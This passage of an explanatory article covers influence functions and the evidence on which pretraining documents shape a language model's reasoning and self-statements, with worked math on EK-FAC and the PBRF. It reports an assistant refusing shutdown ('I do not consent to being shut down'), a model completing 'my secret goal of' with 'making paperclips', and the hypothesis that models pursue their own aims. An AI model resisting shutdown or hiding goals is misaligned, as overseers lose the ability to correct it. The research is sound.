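# Influence-function evidence on which pretraining documents shape a language model's reasoning and its statements about itself

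## The question and the material: training stages, documents and model outputs

Influence functions are a statistical tool for estimating how much a single training example raised or lowered the probability of a given model output. For a language model, the output is a piece of text, and the training examples are passages from the web pages, books and code it was trained on. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used this tool to investigate which training text had made a particular reply from an early Anthropic AI assistant likely. A user had told the assistant that an experiment was over and that it was time to shut the assistant down, which required its consent. The assistant replied "I do not consent to being shut down" and explained that it enjoyed living and learning.

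Grosse and colleagues point out that a model could arrive at any single output in many ways, from plain memorization to creative problem solving. It could have copied this reply from a novel, or it could have worked out that shutdown would end its learning. These routes should depend on different training text, which is why researchers go back to the data. The same reasoning applies to a correct arithmetic solution, which doesn't show whether the model calculated the answer or remembered it.

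### How a language model learns from text

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unhappy" might split into "un" and "happy"). Its basic operation is next-token prediction. Given "The first President of the United States was", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a good model gives most of the probability to "George". After adding "George" to the text, the model predicts again and gives "Washington" the highest probability. It writes longer answers the same way, one token at a time. The starting text is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the completion. Together they form a query, whose origin researchers want to explain.

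The probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the model gives "George" a probability of 0.8 and then gives "Washington" 0.95. The completion "George Washington" has probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Such products shrink very fast, so researchers work with the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(\text{completion} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_t \log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{everything before it})$$

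For "George Washington" this log-probability is about −0.27. Flipping the sign gives the completion's information content, 0.27 nats, where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. An answer of 60 tokens, each with probability 0.5, carries about 42 nats. The chance of that exact wording is roughly one in a billion billion, even if the answer is ordinary. Raising a log-probability by 1 multiplies the probability by e, or about 2.7, but this is a small part of the 42 nats that separate such an answer from certainty. The influence scores discussed later use the same scale.

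A language model turns a prompt into probabilities using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The straight line y = ax + b has two parameters, a and b, while a language model has billions. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted a text. For language models, the loss is the negative log-probability of the tokens that came next in the text, so it is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave that token 0.9. The gradient lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. If increasing a by 0.01 increases the loss by 0.02, the entry for a is 2, and the training step lowers a slightly. Each passage in the training data therefore changes all the parameters slightly, and methods for tracing an output back to its sources aim to identify which of these changes mattered for that output.

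Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of a huge collection of books, news, code and forum posts. Predicting text well can require complex skills. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, where continuing correctly requires the algorithm for multiplying numbers of several digits. The model that pretraining produces is called the base model, and it continues whatever text it receives, including fiction. For example, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, completed a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue this story well, a model has to keep track of what each character knows and wants.

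Fine-tuning is all training after pretraining, and it turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its parameters to make helpful and accurate replies more probable. Given a bare question, a base model might continue with four more questions, as on an exam sheet, whereas a fine-tuned model answers it. A base model assigns some probability to every possible completion, including one that a fine-tuned assistant wrote, so it makes sense to ask how pretraining contributed to the refusal of shutdown even though a fine-tuned model produced it.

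### Three questions about where an output came from

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines training-data attribution as estimating how a model's output would change if someone removed a training example or gave it a different weight. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) note in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that some researchers use "attribution" for finding sources that support a statement, and others for finding training data that led the model to make it. The second use covers two different questions, whether a document changed the model and whether it was necessary for the model's behavior, so there are three questions to keep apart.

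Finding which documents contain the answer is a search problem. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its full training data of trillions of tokens. A match can show where a phrase occurs, but not whether the occurrence had any effect. Worledge and colleagues use the question "What is the diameter of the moon?" and the answer "3,475 kilometers". A page with that figure supports the answer whichever model gave it, even if no model ever trained on the page. A looser kind of search ranks training passages by how similarly the model represents them internally. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes this approach and explicitly makes no claim that it shows causal influence.

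The documents that state a fact are often not the ones that most increase a model's probability of giving it as an answer. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, using about 5,400 factual prompts and a model with 8 billion parameters. They searched its pretraining data with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, and with TrackStar, their own gradient-based method. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, placing at least one in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. To measure a passage's effect, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. Passages from BM25 raised that probability by 0.83% on average, compared with 2.11% for those from TrackStar.

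Some of the influential passages supported the answer without stating it. For a prompt about the native language of a man named Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Other passages strengthened the model's general expectations about names or places, and a few were noise. The effect measure somewhat favors gradient methods, because one extra training step is close to what those methods estimate. It still shows that a passage can state a fact without helping the model much to predict it, and that passages that don't state the fact can help.

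Only retraining can directly show which documents would change a model's behavior if they were removed. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that removing relevant documents and retraining lowered the model's average accuracy under every intervention. The effect of removing a single document is usually much less clear. If ten thousand pages give the moon's diameter, each of them pushed the model toward the right figure, but deleting any one leaves the answer unchanged. According to *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), removing one example from a large dataset also changes the trained model so little that researchers need many training runs to distinguish the change from the randomness of training.

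A deletion could make the answer "3,475 kilometers" slightly less probable even though the model still gives it. Worledge and colleagues propose a stricter test of whether behavior has changed, based on the retrained model's answer. Under this test, "At least 3,000 kilometers" would count as a change because it no longer supports the original answer, but "3,475,000 meters" would not, because only the units differ.

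In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that differences between methods are not all measurement error, because there is no single true influence for every method to approximate. They used an image classifier simple enough for influence to be calculated exactly, and the ranking of training examples still depended on whether they removed an example or gave it extra weight. In their view, a claim of influence is incomplete until it specifies the behavior, the change to the training data, and how the model adapts to that change.

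Influence functions address a narrow version of the question of which documents changed the model. They estimate how slightly increasing one document's weight would change the log-probability of a completion, starting from the current model. A high score therefore does not show that the document contains the answer or that deleting it would remove the behavior.

### The two main studies

Two studies supply most of the evidence. Grosse and colleagues (2023), at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, examined four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), mainly at University College London and the company Cohere, examined two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Both teams scored pretraining text in pieces of 512 tokens, which are called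 "documents" from here on. All of these models are far smaller and older than the assistants of late 2026. The 2023 models were also much smaller than the largest models of the time, and smaller than the assistant whose replies Grosse and colleagues wanted to explain.

### What the evidence is meant to decide

A language model might solve a reasoning problem by retrieving stored answers or by applying a learned procedure. Ruis and colleagues gave their smaller model problems such as (7 − 4) × 7, to be worked out step by step. The model wrote that 7 − 4 = 3, then that 3 × 7 = 21. It may have combined two calculations that appeared in its training data, possibly in separate documents. If so, a few documents containing exactly those calculations should account for much of the influence, and a problem with other numbers should have different influential documents. Alternatively, the model may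 have learned from many examples to work out the brackets first and then multiply. In that case, the influential documents should show those steps, whatever the numbers, and the same documents should each contribute a little to many problems.

Factual questions are a useful comparison. No procedure yields the height of Mount Everest, so a model that gives it must have stored it. A model could also combine the two, remembering small sums while having learned the order of the steps. The difference matters to developers because if models mostly retrieve, the training data must cover every important case, whereas a model that learns procedures could handle many cases after seeing a smaller number of good demonstrations.

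There are three candidate explanations for statements that an assistant makes about itself, such as a refusal to be shut down. The first is copying, in which the model stitches together phrases from its training data without regard to their meaning. A search should then turn up sentences nearly identical to the reply. The second is thematic imitation, in which the model has picked up how certain kinds of characters talk in certain situations, such as a ship's computer whose crew is about to switch it off, and writes new lines in the same spirit. The influential documents would then share a theme with the reply but few of its words. The third is planning, in which the model pursues a goal, works out that shutdown would get in the way, and objects for that reason. Grosse and colleagues thought that documents about complex plans might then rank high, but that a general ability to plan could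 draw on so many documents that none of them stands out. Planning is therefore harder than copying to rule out by reading the top-ranked documents.

Grosse and colleagues considered elaborate planning implausible for the models of 2023. The disagreement has become more pressing as systems have become more capable, and Marks and colleagues set out a current version of it. They think a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain what users see. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4 was asked what set it apart from other assistants and was given an opening for its private reasoning that broke off after "my secret goal of". It continued with "making paperclips", a stock motive from writing about AI takeover that Marks and colleagues find extremely implausible as a product of fine-tuning.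 The supplied opening strongly suggests a sinister answer, so the example is better evidence that the model has learned the stereotype than that it would act on it.

The opposing view is that the underlying model has its own aims and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the Assistant character explains an assistant's behavior. The answer affects how developers can respond to behavior such as a refusal of shutdown. If the refusal is imitation, they can work on its source, for example by adding stories about AI systems that accept being switched off. But a model with its own aims might learn to tell those stories well without giving up its aims.

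## How the influence of one document is computed

A document's influence score estimates how much one more copy of the document in the training data would change the log-probability of a completion. Measuring that change directly would require adding the copy and training the model again, which is impractical for millions of documents. Researchers instead use influence functions to calculate the score from the finished model. The statistician Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017.

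### The classical formula

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and always predicts θ. Its training data are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and its loss on each number is half the squared error. The average loss is lowest when θ equals the mean, which is 3. Adding a fifth number, 8, would raise the best θ. An influence function estimates the size of this increase without refitting the model.

For the general case, write $z_1, \dots, z_N$ for the training documents, $\theta$ for the full list of parameters and $L(z, \theta)$ for the loss on a document $z$. Training looks for the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss $J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$. To add a document $z_m$ gradually, give it an extra weight $\epsilon$ and follow the best parameters as the weight grows:

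$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m, \theta)$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ these are the original parameters. Each document already has a weight of $1/N$ in the average, so $\epsilon = 1/N$ corresponds to one more copy. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $\epsilon$ must be zero too. The weight enters the equation directly, and it also enters through the parameters, which move as the weight grows. Differentiating both and then setting $\epsilon$ to 0 gives

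$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m, \theta^*)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss, a square table of second derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th entry of the gradient changes as parameter $j$ increases, so $H$ describes how the loss curves around the minimum. If $H$ has an inverse, the implicit function theorem guarantees that the path $\theta^*(\epsilon)$ exists and is smooth near $\epsilon = 0$.

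In the example with the numbers, the curvature is 1 and the gradient of the loss on 8 is 3 − 8 = −5, so θ initially rises at a rate of 5 per unit of extra weight on 8. With four numbers, adding another copy of 8 corresponds to an extra weight of 1/4, so the formula predicts a rise of 1.25. The true new mean is 20/5 = 4, a rise of 1. The prediction is too high because the formula follows a straight line while the true path curves. The error is much smaller with 1,000 numbers averaging 3, where the predicted rise is 0.005 and the true rise is 0.004995.

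Researchers usually want the effect on an output and have little use for the effect on billions of parameters. Grosse and colleagues therefore measure $f(\theta) = \log p(\text{completion} \mid \text{prompt})$. By the chain rule, the rate at which $f$ changes is

$$I_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*)$$

Multiplying this rate by $1/N$ gives the estimated change, in nats, from adding one more copy of the document. $N$ is the same for every document, so this step doesn't affect their ranking. Removing a copy corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$, so the estimated change has the same size but the opposite sign.

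The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The negative gradient $-\nabla L(z_m)$ is the direction in which training on the document would move the parameters. The inverse Hessian adjusts this movement for the rest of the training data. In directions where the loss curves steeply, even a small step makes the model worse on other documents, so the best parameters move only a little, while in flat directions they can move much further. The gradient $\nabla f$ measures how sensitive the completion's log-probability is to each parameter. A document gets a high positive score if its adjusted movement makes the completion more probable.

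### Why the formula breaks down for large networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has only one minimum, that training reached it, and that the loss curves upward in every direction around it. Simple statistical models, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, meet all three assumptions, but large neural networks usually don't.

The Hessian can lack an inverse even in a network with two parameters. Suppose the network's output is the product ab, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Infinitely many pairs fit the target perfectly, including a = 1, b = 1 and a = 2, b = ½. At a = b = 1, the curvature is zero in the direction that raises a and lowers b by the same amount. The Hessian has no inverse there because inverting it would mean dividing by zero. A language model with billions of parameters has many such directions.

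Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money or to avoid overfitting. Suppose training of the small network stopped at a = b = 0.5, where the output is only 0.25. The gradient isn't zero there, so the equation that started the derivation is false. The curvature is −0.25 in the direction that raises a and b together. Dividing by this negative curvature reverses the sign, so a document that raised both parameters would be scored as if it had lowered them.

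Several research groups had already found that influence functions predicted the results of retraining poorly in neural networks, and some had called the method fragile. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, asked where the disagreement came from. They began with a model retrained from scratch without one training example, and changed the procedure step by step until it became the influence estimate. This split the disagreement into five parts:

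- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained parameters.
- The proximity gap appears when a penalty keeps the new parameters near the old ones.
- The non-convergence gap appears when the procedure removes the effect of simply training for longer.
- The linearization error comes from replacing a curved response with a straight line.
- The solver error comes from working out the inverse Hessian only approximately.

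The three gaps were larger than the two errors across tasks that included regression, image classification and language modeling. For a small network trained on a regression dataset called Energy, the warm-start and non-convergence gaps each changed the outputs by an average distance of 0.016 and the proximity gap by 0.001, while both errors rounded to 0.000. In a two-layer language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest of the five.

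Bae and colleagues use the word "gap" deliberately. They think an influence estimate is a fairly accurate answer to a different question from the one about retraining, and they specify what that question is.

### The question the repaired score answers

Their replacement is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It starts from the parameters the model actually has, $\theta^s$, whether or not training had finished. It then gives one document a little extra weight while two penalties hold the model in place:

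$$\theta^s(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} D_i\big(h(\theta, x_i),\, h(\theta^s, x_i)\big) \;+\; \epsilon\, L(z_m, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

The middle term is the loss on the document of interest. The last term penalizes any movement of the parameters away from their present values, and the constant $\lambda$, called the damping, sets its strength. The first term penalizes changes in the model's outputs $h$ on the training data. It measures them with a Bregman divergence, the amount by which a convex loss exceeds its own straight-line approximation:

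$$D_i(y, y^s) = L_i(y) - L_i(y^s) - \nabla L_i(y^s)^\top (y - y^s)$$

For a language model, the Bregman term has the same effect as training the model to reproduce its own current predictions. Suppose the model gives "George" a probability of 0.8 after "The first President of the United States was", and "George" is the actual next word. Raising the probability to 0.9 would lower the ordinary loss from 0.22 to 0.11, so ordinary training favors that change. The Bregman term instead adds a penalty of about 0.04 (if the other tokens keep their relative probabilities), because 0.9 differs from the model's earlier prediction. More training on the rest of the data therefore doesn't change the model by itself, and any change comes from the added document.

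The present parameters are now a minimum by construction. As the derivation in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) shows, neither penalty is ever negative and both are zero at $\theta^s$, so the implicit function theorem applies again. The steps are the same as before, and they lead to

$$I_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^s), \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\big[\,J_h^\top H_y J_h\,\big]$$

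where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. $J_h$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, $H_y$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs, and the average runs over the training data. The true Hessian is the sum of $G$ and a remainder that describes how the network's outputs themselves bend as the parameters change. The remainder can produce negative curvature, and $G$ cannot, as long as the loss is a convex function of the outputs. At a = b = 0.5 in the small network, $G$ gives a curvature of 0.5 in the direction where the true value was −0.25. In the direction that raises a and lowers b, $G$ gives zero, so the inverse still needs the damping.

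$G$ approximates the Hessian for the classical question, but it is exact for the PBRF. *Steering by Influence* (2026) also notes that the damped Gauss-Newton formula gives the exact influence for the PBRF rather than for the classical question. The formula is still only a first-order estimate of the response, because it uses the initial slope and ignores how that slope changes as the document's weight grows.

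The repaired score measures how the finished model would change if one document were given slightly more weight and the model otherwise had to stay as it is. It no longer measures what would have happened if the document had been missing from the start. Bae and colleagues argue that this change is acceptable because much of what retraining alters comes from the extra training time, which obscures the effect of a particular example. They also argue that the usual applications, such as finding mislabeled examples, don't need an exact prediction of retraining.

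Influence scores are weaker evidence about where a behavior came from, because they estimate how more text like a given document would change the present model. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss training events in which several weight matrices must change together, such as the formation of induction heads, which are attention mechanisms that copy earlier patterns in a text. A document that helped such a mechanism form could have little effect on a model that already has it. Similarly, if a passage from a novel scores high for a model's refusal to be shut down, more text like it would make the present model slightly more likely to refuse, but the model may have first picked up the pattern from something else.

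### Making the inverse affordable

The formula includes the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. But researchers only need the product of the inverse and the query's gradient $\nabla f$, which they compute once per query and then combine with the gradient of each document. Computing all the document gradients is a separate and very large task, which the next section covers.

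The standard algorithm for computing the product without storing the matrix is LiSSA, which works like a geometric series. We can divide 1 by 0.5 using only multiplication and addition if we start with 1, then repeatedly multiply by 1 − 0.5 and add 1. The results are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. LiSSA does this with matrices, estimating the curvature from a small batch of training data at each step. The series converges slowly where the curvature is low. Dividing by 0.01 takes roughly 460 steps to come within 1% of the answer. For a neural network, each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, a good result often takes thousands of steps, and the whole procedure must be repeated for every query.

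Grosse and colleagues instead built a compact approximation of $G$ that they could invert directly. It builds on Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which James Martens and Roger Grosse developed in 2015 to speed up training.

K-FAC first treats the layers as independent. It ignores any curvature that involves parameters from two different layers, so the huge matrix splits into one block per layer, and each block can be inverted separately. The blocks are still too large to invert. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries.

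The second simplification uses the way gradients arise inside a layer. The gradient for the weight that connects input i to output j is the product of two numbers, the activation of input i and the gradient at output j. The block contains the averages of products of such gradients. K-FAC assumes that activations and output gradients are statistically independent, which allows it to average them separately:

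$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[\,aa^\top \otimes dd^\top\,\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[dd^\top\big] = A \otimes S$$

Here $a$ is the list of input activations and $d$ is the list of output gradients. $A$ and $S$ are their covariance matrices (without subtracting the means), which record how large the entries are and how they vary together. The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. The layer with 4 million weights now needs only a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, about 17 million entries in total. The inverse also needs only two matrices of these sizes, because $(A \otimes S)^{-1} = A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$.

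To estimate the output gradients, researchers sample a token from the model's predicted next-token probabilities and compute the gradient as if that token had been correct. For these language models, averaging over such samples gives $G$ exactly. Using the actual next tokens in the text would give a different and less suitable matrix.

The independence assumption can be badly wrong. For example, suppose a single weight's input activation and output gradient are both 2 for half of the tokens and both 0 for the rest. The weight's gradient is the product of the two, so it is 4 for half of the tokens, and the true average of its square is 8. K-FAC averages the squared activation and the squared output gradient separately, gets 2 for each, and multiplies them to get 4. If the activation were instead 0 whenever the output gradient was 2, and 2 whenever it was 0, the true average would be 0 and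 K-FAC would still give 4.

EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, repairs part of this error. A symmetric matrix such as $A \otimes S$ has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and a number for each direction, its eigenvalue. For a curvature matrix, the eigenvalue is the steepness of the curvature along that direction. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC found and measures the steepness again. It projects actual gradients onto each direction and averages their squares:

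$$G_\ell \approx (Q_A \otimes Q_S)\, \Lambda\, (Q_A \otimes Q_S)^\top, \qquad \Lambda_{ii} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big((Q_A \otimes Q_S)^\top g\big)_i^2\Big]$$

$Q_A$ and $Q_S$ contain the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, $g$ is the layer's gradient, and $\Lambda$ holds the new eigenvalues. In the example with one weight, the corrected value would be exactly 8. To apply the inverse, the method writes the query's gradient in the basis defined by the eigenvectors, divides each component by $\Lambda_{ii} + \lambda$, and converts the result back to the original basis.

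The correction is especially useful for language models because they apply the same weights to every token, so the gradient for a document is a sum over its 512 tokens. The average square of that sum would be 512 times that of one token's contribution if the contributions were unrelated and averaged zero, and 512² times if they were identical. Real directions lie between these cases, with grammar probably closer to the unrelated case and the topic of a text closer to the identical one. Grosse and colleagues compute the directions as if tokens were independent, then refit the eigenvalues using the full sums.

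According to *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), EK-FAC is provably at least as close to $G_\ell$ as K-FAC when error is measured as the sum of squared differences between entries. But EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions, and its new eigenvalues can't correct them if the true curvature runs along others. It also still ignores the connections between layers. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) identifies a smaller source of error in the usual practice of drawing only one random label per input.

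It is less clear whether the correction improves the scores in practice. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, trained small networks on 1,797 images of handwritten digits and introduced the approximations one at a time. More accurate curvature consistently gave better influence scores, and K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues caused most of the drop in quality. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, saw no clear benefit from the correction in GPT-2-type language models and used plain K-FAC. They compressed the gradients, scaled them to equal length, and judged the scores by whether they picked out sentences with a known property. The two results can both be right because this test does not measure numerical accuracy.

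### Further shortcuts in the large models

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Grosse and colleagues computed influence through the MLP weights only and treated all other parameters, including attention, as fixed. They chose the MLPs because these hold most of the parameters and because earlier research had located factual knowledge there. They accept that this choice probably misses some influence. If a document affects a completion mainly by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to, its score will be too low.

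EK-FAC has to store two matrices of eigenvectors and one eigenvalue per weight, which for a typical MLP layer adds 5.25 times the memory of the weights. To save memory on the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues also split each of the matrices $A$ and $S$ into two blocks and ignored the entries outside those blocks, which halved the memory these matrices needed. When they tried such splits on their 810-million-parameter model, the scores agreed slightly less well with those from the full method.

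The damping for each layer is 0.1 times the mean eigenvalue of that layer's curvature matrix. The scale of the curvature can differ greatly between layers, so a single damping value for all of them could be negligible in one layer and overwhelming in another.

### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 4 for the first, 0.01 for the second and no interaction between them. The mean eigenvalue is 2.005, so the damping is 0.2005. The gradient of the query's log-probability is (1, 1), so raising either parameter raises the completion's log-probability at the same rate. The gradient of document A's log-probability is (2, 0), and the gradient of document B's is (0, 0.2). Because the loss is the negative log-probability, using these gradients removes the minus sign from the formula.

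The simplest score is the dot product of the two gradients, which ignores curvature. It gives A a score of 1 × 2 = 2 and B a score of 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. With the damped inverse, A's score is 2 / (4 + 0.2005) ≈ 0.48 and B's is 0.2 / (0.01 + 0.2005) ≈ 0.95, so B ranks above A.

| Treatment of curvature | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 2 | 0.2 |
| Inverse without damping | 0.5 | 20 |
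| Inverse with damping 0.2005 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Inverse with damping 10 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Document A pushes hard on a parameter that many other predictions depend on, so the rest of the training data largely cancels the push, while document B pushes gently on a parameter that little else in the training data constrains. In a real model, a high-curvature direction might affect common words in every kind of text, and a low-curvature one might matter only for a rare topic. *Steering by Influence* similarly describes the correction as favoring influence specific to a concept over changes that disturb the model broadly.

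The scores in the table also depend heavily on the damping. Without damping, B would score 20, mostly because of division by a very small number. With too much damping, the differences in curvature hardly matter and A leads again, as in the plain dot product. A overtakes B at a damping of about 0.43, only around twice the value used here. Bae and colleagues found a related trade-off, in which more damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap.

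### How accurate the scores are

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against the PBRF. They trained small networks on two regression datasets and three image datasets, picked ten test examples per dataset, and estimated the influence of 500 random training examples on each. They computed the reference values by optimizing the PBRF objective directly until it converged. They also ran a version of the test on the model with 810 million parameters, using five queries that included the refusal of shutdown. They could only approximate the PBRF for this model, which they did by running many optimization steps.

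On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA correlated better with the PBRF than the plain dot product did. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and, for ten queries, orders of magnitude faster, even counting the time to fit the curvature. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top documents from EK-FAC clearly shared words with the query, while those from the dot product had no noticeable relation to it.

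Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, ran a similar comparison on a tiny language model with about 1.6 million MLP and attention parameters. For ten queries with 500 candidate passages each, they measured how well each method reproduced the ranking produced by conjugate gradient, another step-by-step method for computing the product with the inverse matrix. This comparison tests only the approximation of the inverse, not the other differences from the PBRF.

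| Method | Rank correlation with the reference | One-time setup | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | (reference) | none | 914 seconds |
| LiSSA | 0.518 | none | 1.25 hours |
| Plain dot product | 0.219 | none | 5.8 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.612 | 1.17 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP weights only | 0.523 | 1.14 hours | 2.6 seconds |

EK-FAC saves time when there are several queries. For a single query, it takes nearly as long as LiSSA because fitting the curvature takes over an hour. For ten queries, it takes about 1.2 hours in total, while LiSSA takes 12.5. EK-FAC's correlation of 0.612 is far higher than the dot product's, but many documents could still be ranked in a different order. EK-FAC is therefore more reliable for identifying the kinds of documents that tend to rank high than for determining the exact rank of any one document.

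Leaving out attention lowered the correlation from 0.612 to 0.523, a relative drop of 14.5%. Bao and colleagues conclude that attention, with 25% of the analyzed parameters, contributes only 14.5% of the total influence, but a relative drop in correlation doesn't measure a share of influence. The result does suggest that scores from MLP weights alone keep much of the ranking, at least in a model tens of thousands of times smaller than the largest one Grosse and colleagues studied.

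In a separate test of fact retrieval, Bao and colleagues also varied the damping. At the largest value they tried, 0.0001, the influence scores performed about as well as a plain dot product, and using curvature helped only at smaller values. The last row of the two-parameter example shows the same effect.

None of these checks compares the scores with retraining, but Bae and colleagues did so for small image classifiers trained to recognize handwritten digits. They deleted random training examples one at a time and measured the change in the loss on test images. Across five types of network, the linear correlation between influence estimates and the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. The correlation with retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, even though they reused the same starting weights and order of training data to limit randomness. When they instead continued training from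 the already trained weights, it ranged from −0.28 to 0.51. A method can therefore match the PBRF closely and still fail to predict the effect of deleting an example and retraining.

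## How millions of documents are searched and the rankings read

With EK-FAC, the query's half of an influence score takes little compute. The other half is the gradient of the loss on the document, and a pretraining corpus can contain billions of documents. Computing one of these gradients takes about as much compute as training on the document once, so scoring a whole corpus for a single query takes about as much as pretraining the model. Grosse and colleagues estimated that this would cost millions of dollars for the models of 2023, and a second query would cost the same.

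Saving the gradients for later queries is impractical. A gradient has one number per parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters, each gradient takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The gradients of 5 million documents would fill 70,000 terabytes, and reading them from disk would take longer than computing them again.

### Filtering the documents or sharing the cost

Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the cost. The first was to discard most of the corpus with TF-IDF, a standard keyword-search method that gives rare words more weight than common ones. They used a variant of BM25, in which a document's score is the sum of the weights of the tokens it shares with the query. The weight of a token t is

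$$\text{IDF}(t) = \log\left(\frac{C - n_t + 0.5}{n_t + 0.5} + 1\right)$$

where $C$ is the number of documents in the corpus and $n_t$ is the number that contain the token. In a corpus of 10 million documents, a token that appears in 9 million of them has a weight of 0.1, and a token that appears in 1,000 has a weight of 9.2. Sharing one rare token therefore counts for more than sharing fifty very common ones. For each query, the team kept the 10,000 documents with the highest keyword scores and computed influence only for those.

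This filter takes little compute, but it favors documents that share words with the query, and some of the most interesting influence might come from documents that share only an idea with it. The filter also makes queries hard to compare, because a difference in their influential documents could reflect a real difference in influence or just a difference in which documents passed the filter. The preference for shared words is useful only for checking whether a model copied its answer, because a copied passage shares words with its source.

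The second approach is query batching. A document's gradient is the same for every query, so researchers can compute it once, combine it with the stored gradients of many queries, and then discard it. Memory limits how many queries can be batched, because each query gradient is as large as the set of weights it covers.

Grosse and colleagues got around this limit by compressing the query gradients. Within one layer, a gradient is a table of numbers, and each token of the query contributes a table that is the product of two lists. Thirty pairs of lists can therefore exactly describe the gradient of a 30-token query. The description is no longer exact after the gradient is multiplied by the inverse curvature, but 32 pairs (a "rank-32" approximation) reproduced the influence scores with negligible error on the 52-billion-parameter model. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, 32 pairs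 take 160,000 numbers, compared with 4 million for the full table. The team could then hold hundreds of queries in memory during a single pass through the documents.

Ruis and colleagues processed 100 questions per model in this way, using a faster compression method. They checked it on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, where the compressed scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the uncompressed ones. The correlation fell to 0.93 when they also split the curvature matrices into four blocks, as they did for their 35-billion-parameter model. Batching still requires researchers to choose all their queries in advance, because a new query means another pass through the documents.

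### How much of the corpus the samples cover

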